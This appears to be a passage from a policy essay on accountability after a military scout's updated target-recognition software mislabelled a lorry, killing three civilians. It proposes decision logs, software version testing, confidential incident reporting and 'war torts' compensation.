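Logs could settle much of the argument about who did what. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends that they record what operators could see when they approved an action, as well as the decision itself. In this case, such a log would show that the pilot had one word, no picture and six seconds to decide, which would make it harder to blame the pilot alone. The records of software logic that the Senate committee proposed would not show this.

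The scout should also store its original image, and the air force should keep every old version of the software. Investigators could then run the old version on the same image. If it correctly identified a lorry, the update caused the false label. At the rates in this example, the update would have caused about four in five of the new version's false labels on such lorries, assuming the new version repeats all the old version's mistakes. This test would help with a problem that the legal scholar Laurie Blank, quoted by the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, calls "temporal accountability collapse". The error enters the software during training, sometimes years before a strike, and is hard to trace by the time someone dies.

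Incident reports might have saved the people in the lorry. At an average of two false labels a day, the new software would have made about four in the two days before the attack. If other pilots had noticed just two of them and reported them the same evening, the commander could have gone back to the old version. Pilots report more freely when nobody can use a report against them, as civil aviation has found with confidential reporting. A force could protect people who report near misses and still investigate every death separately, but it needs staff to do this. According to a commentary from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, the American offices responsible for preventing and investigating civilian casualties "have been gutted" under Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon.

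None of these measures compensates the driver's family. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm in war even when they had acted lawfully. The relatives would not have to find the annex or prove what the pilot was thinking. In a partial precedent, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner, up to $300,000 for each victim, without admitting liability.

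At that rate, the three deaths in the valley would cost $900,000. If another week of testing cost $200,000 and had a one in four chance of preventing the attack, it would save $225,000 on average, more than it cost. A state that pays much less per death, or pays only at its discretion, has no such financial incentive to do the extra testing.

Payment can also become a way to end the matter. Sparrow says grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Along with the money, the driver's family should therefore receive the results of the investigation, including that the developer had known about the problem with long loads.
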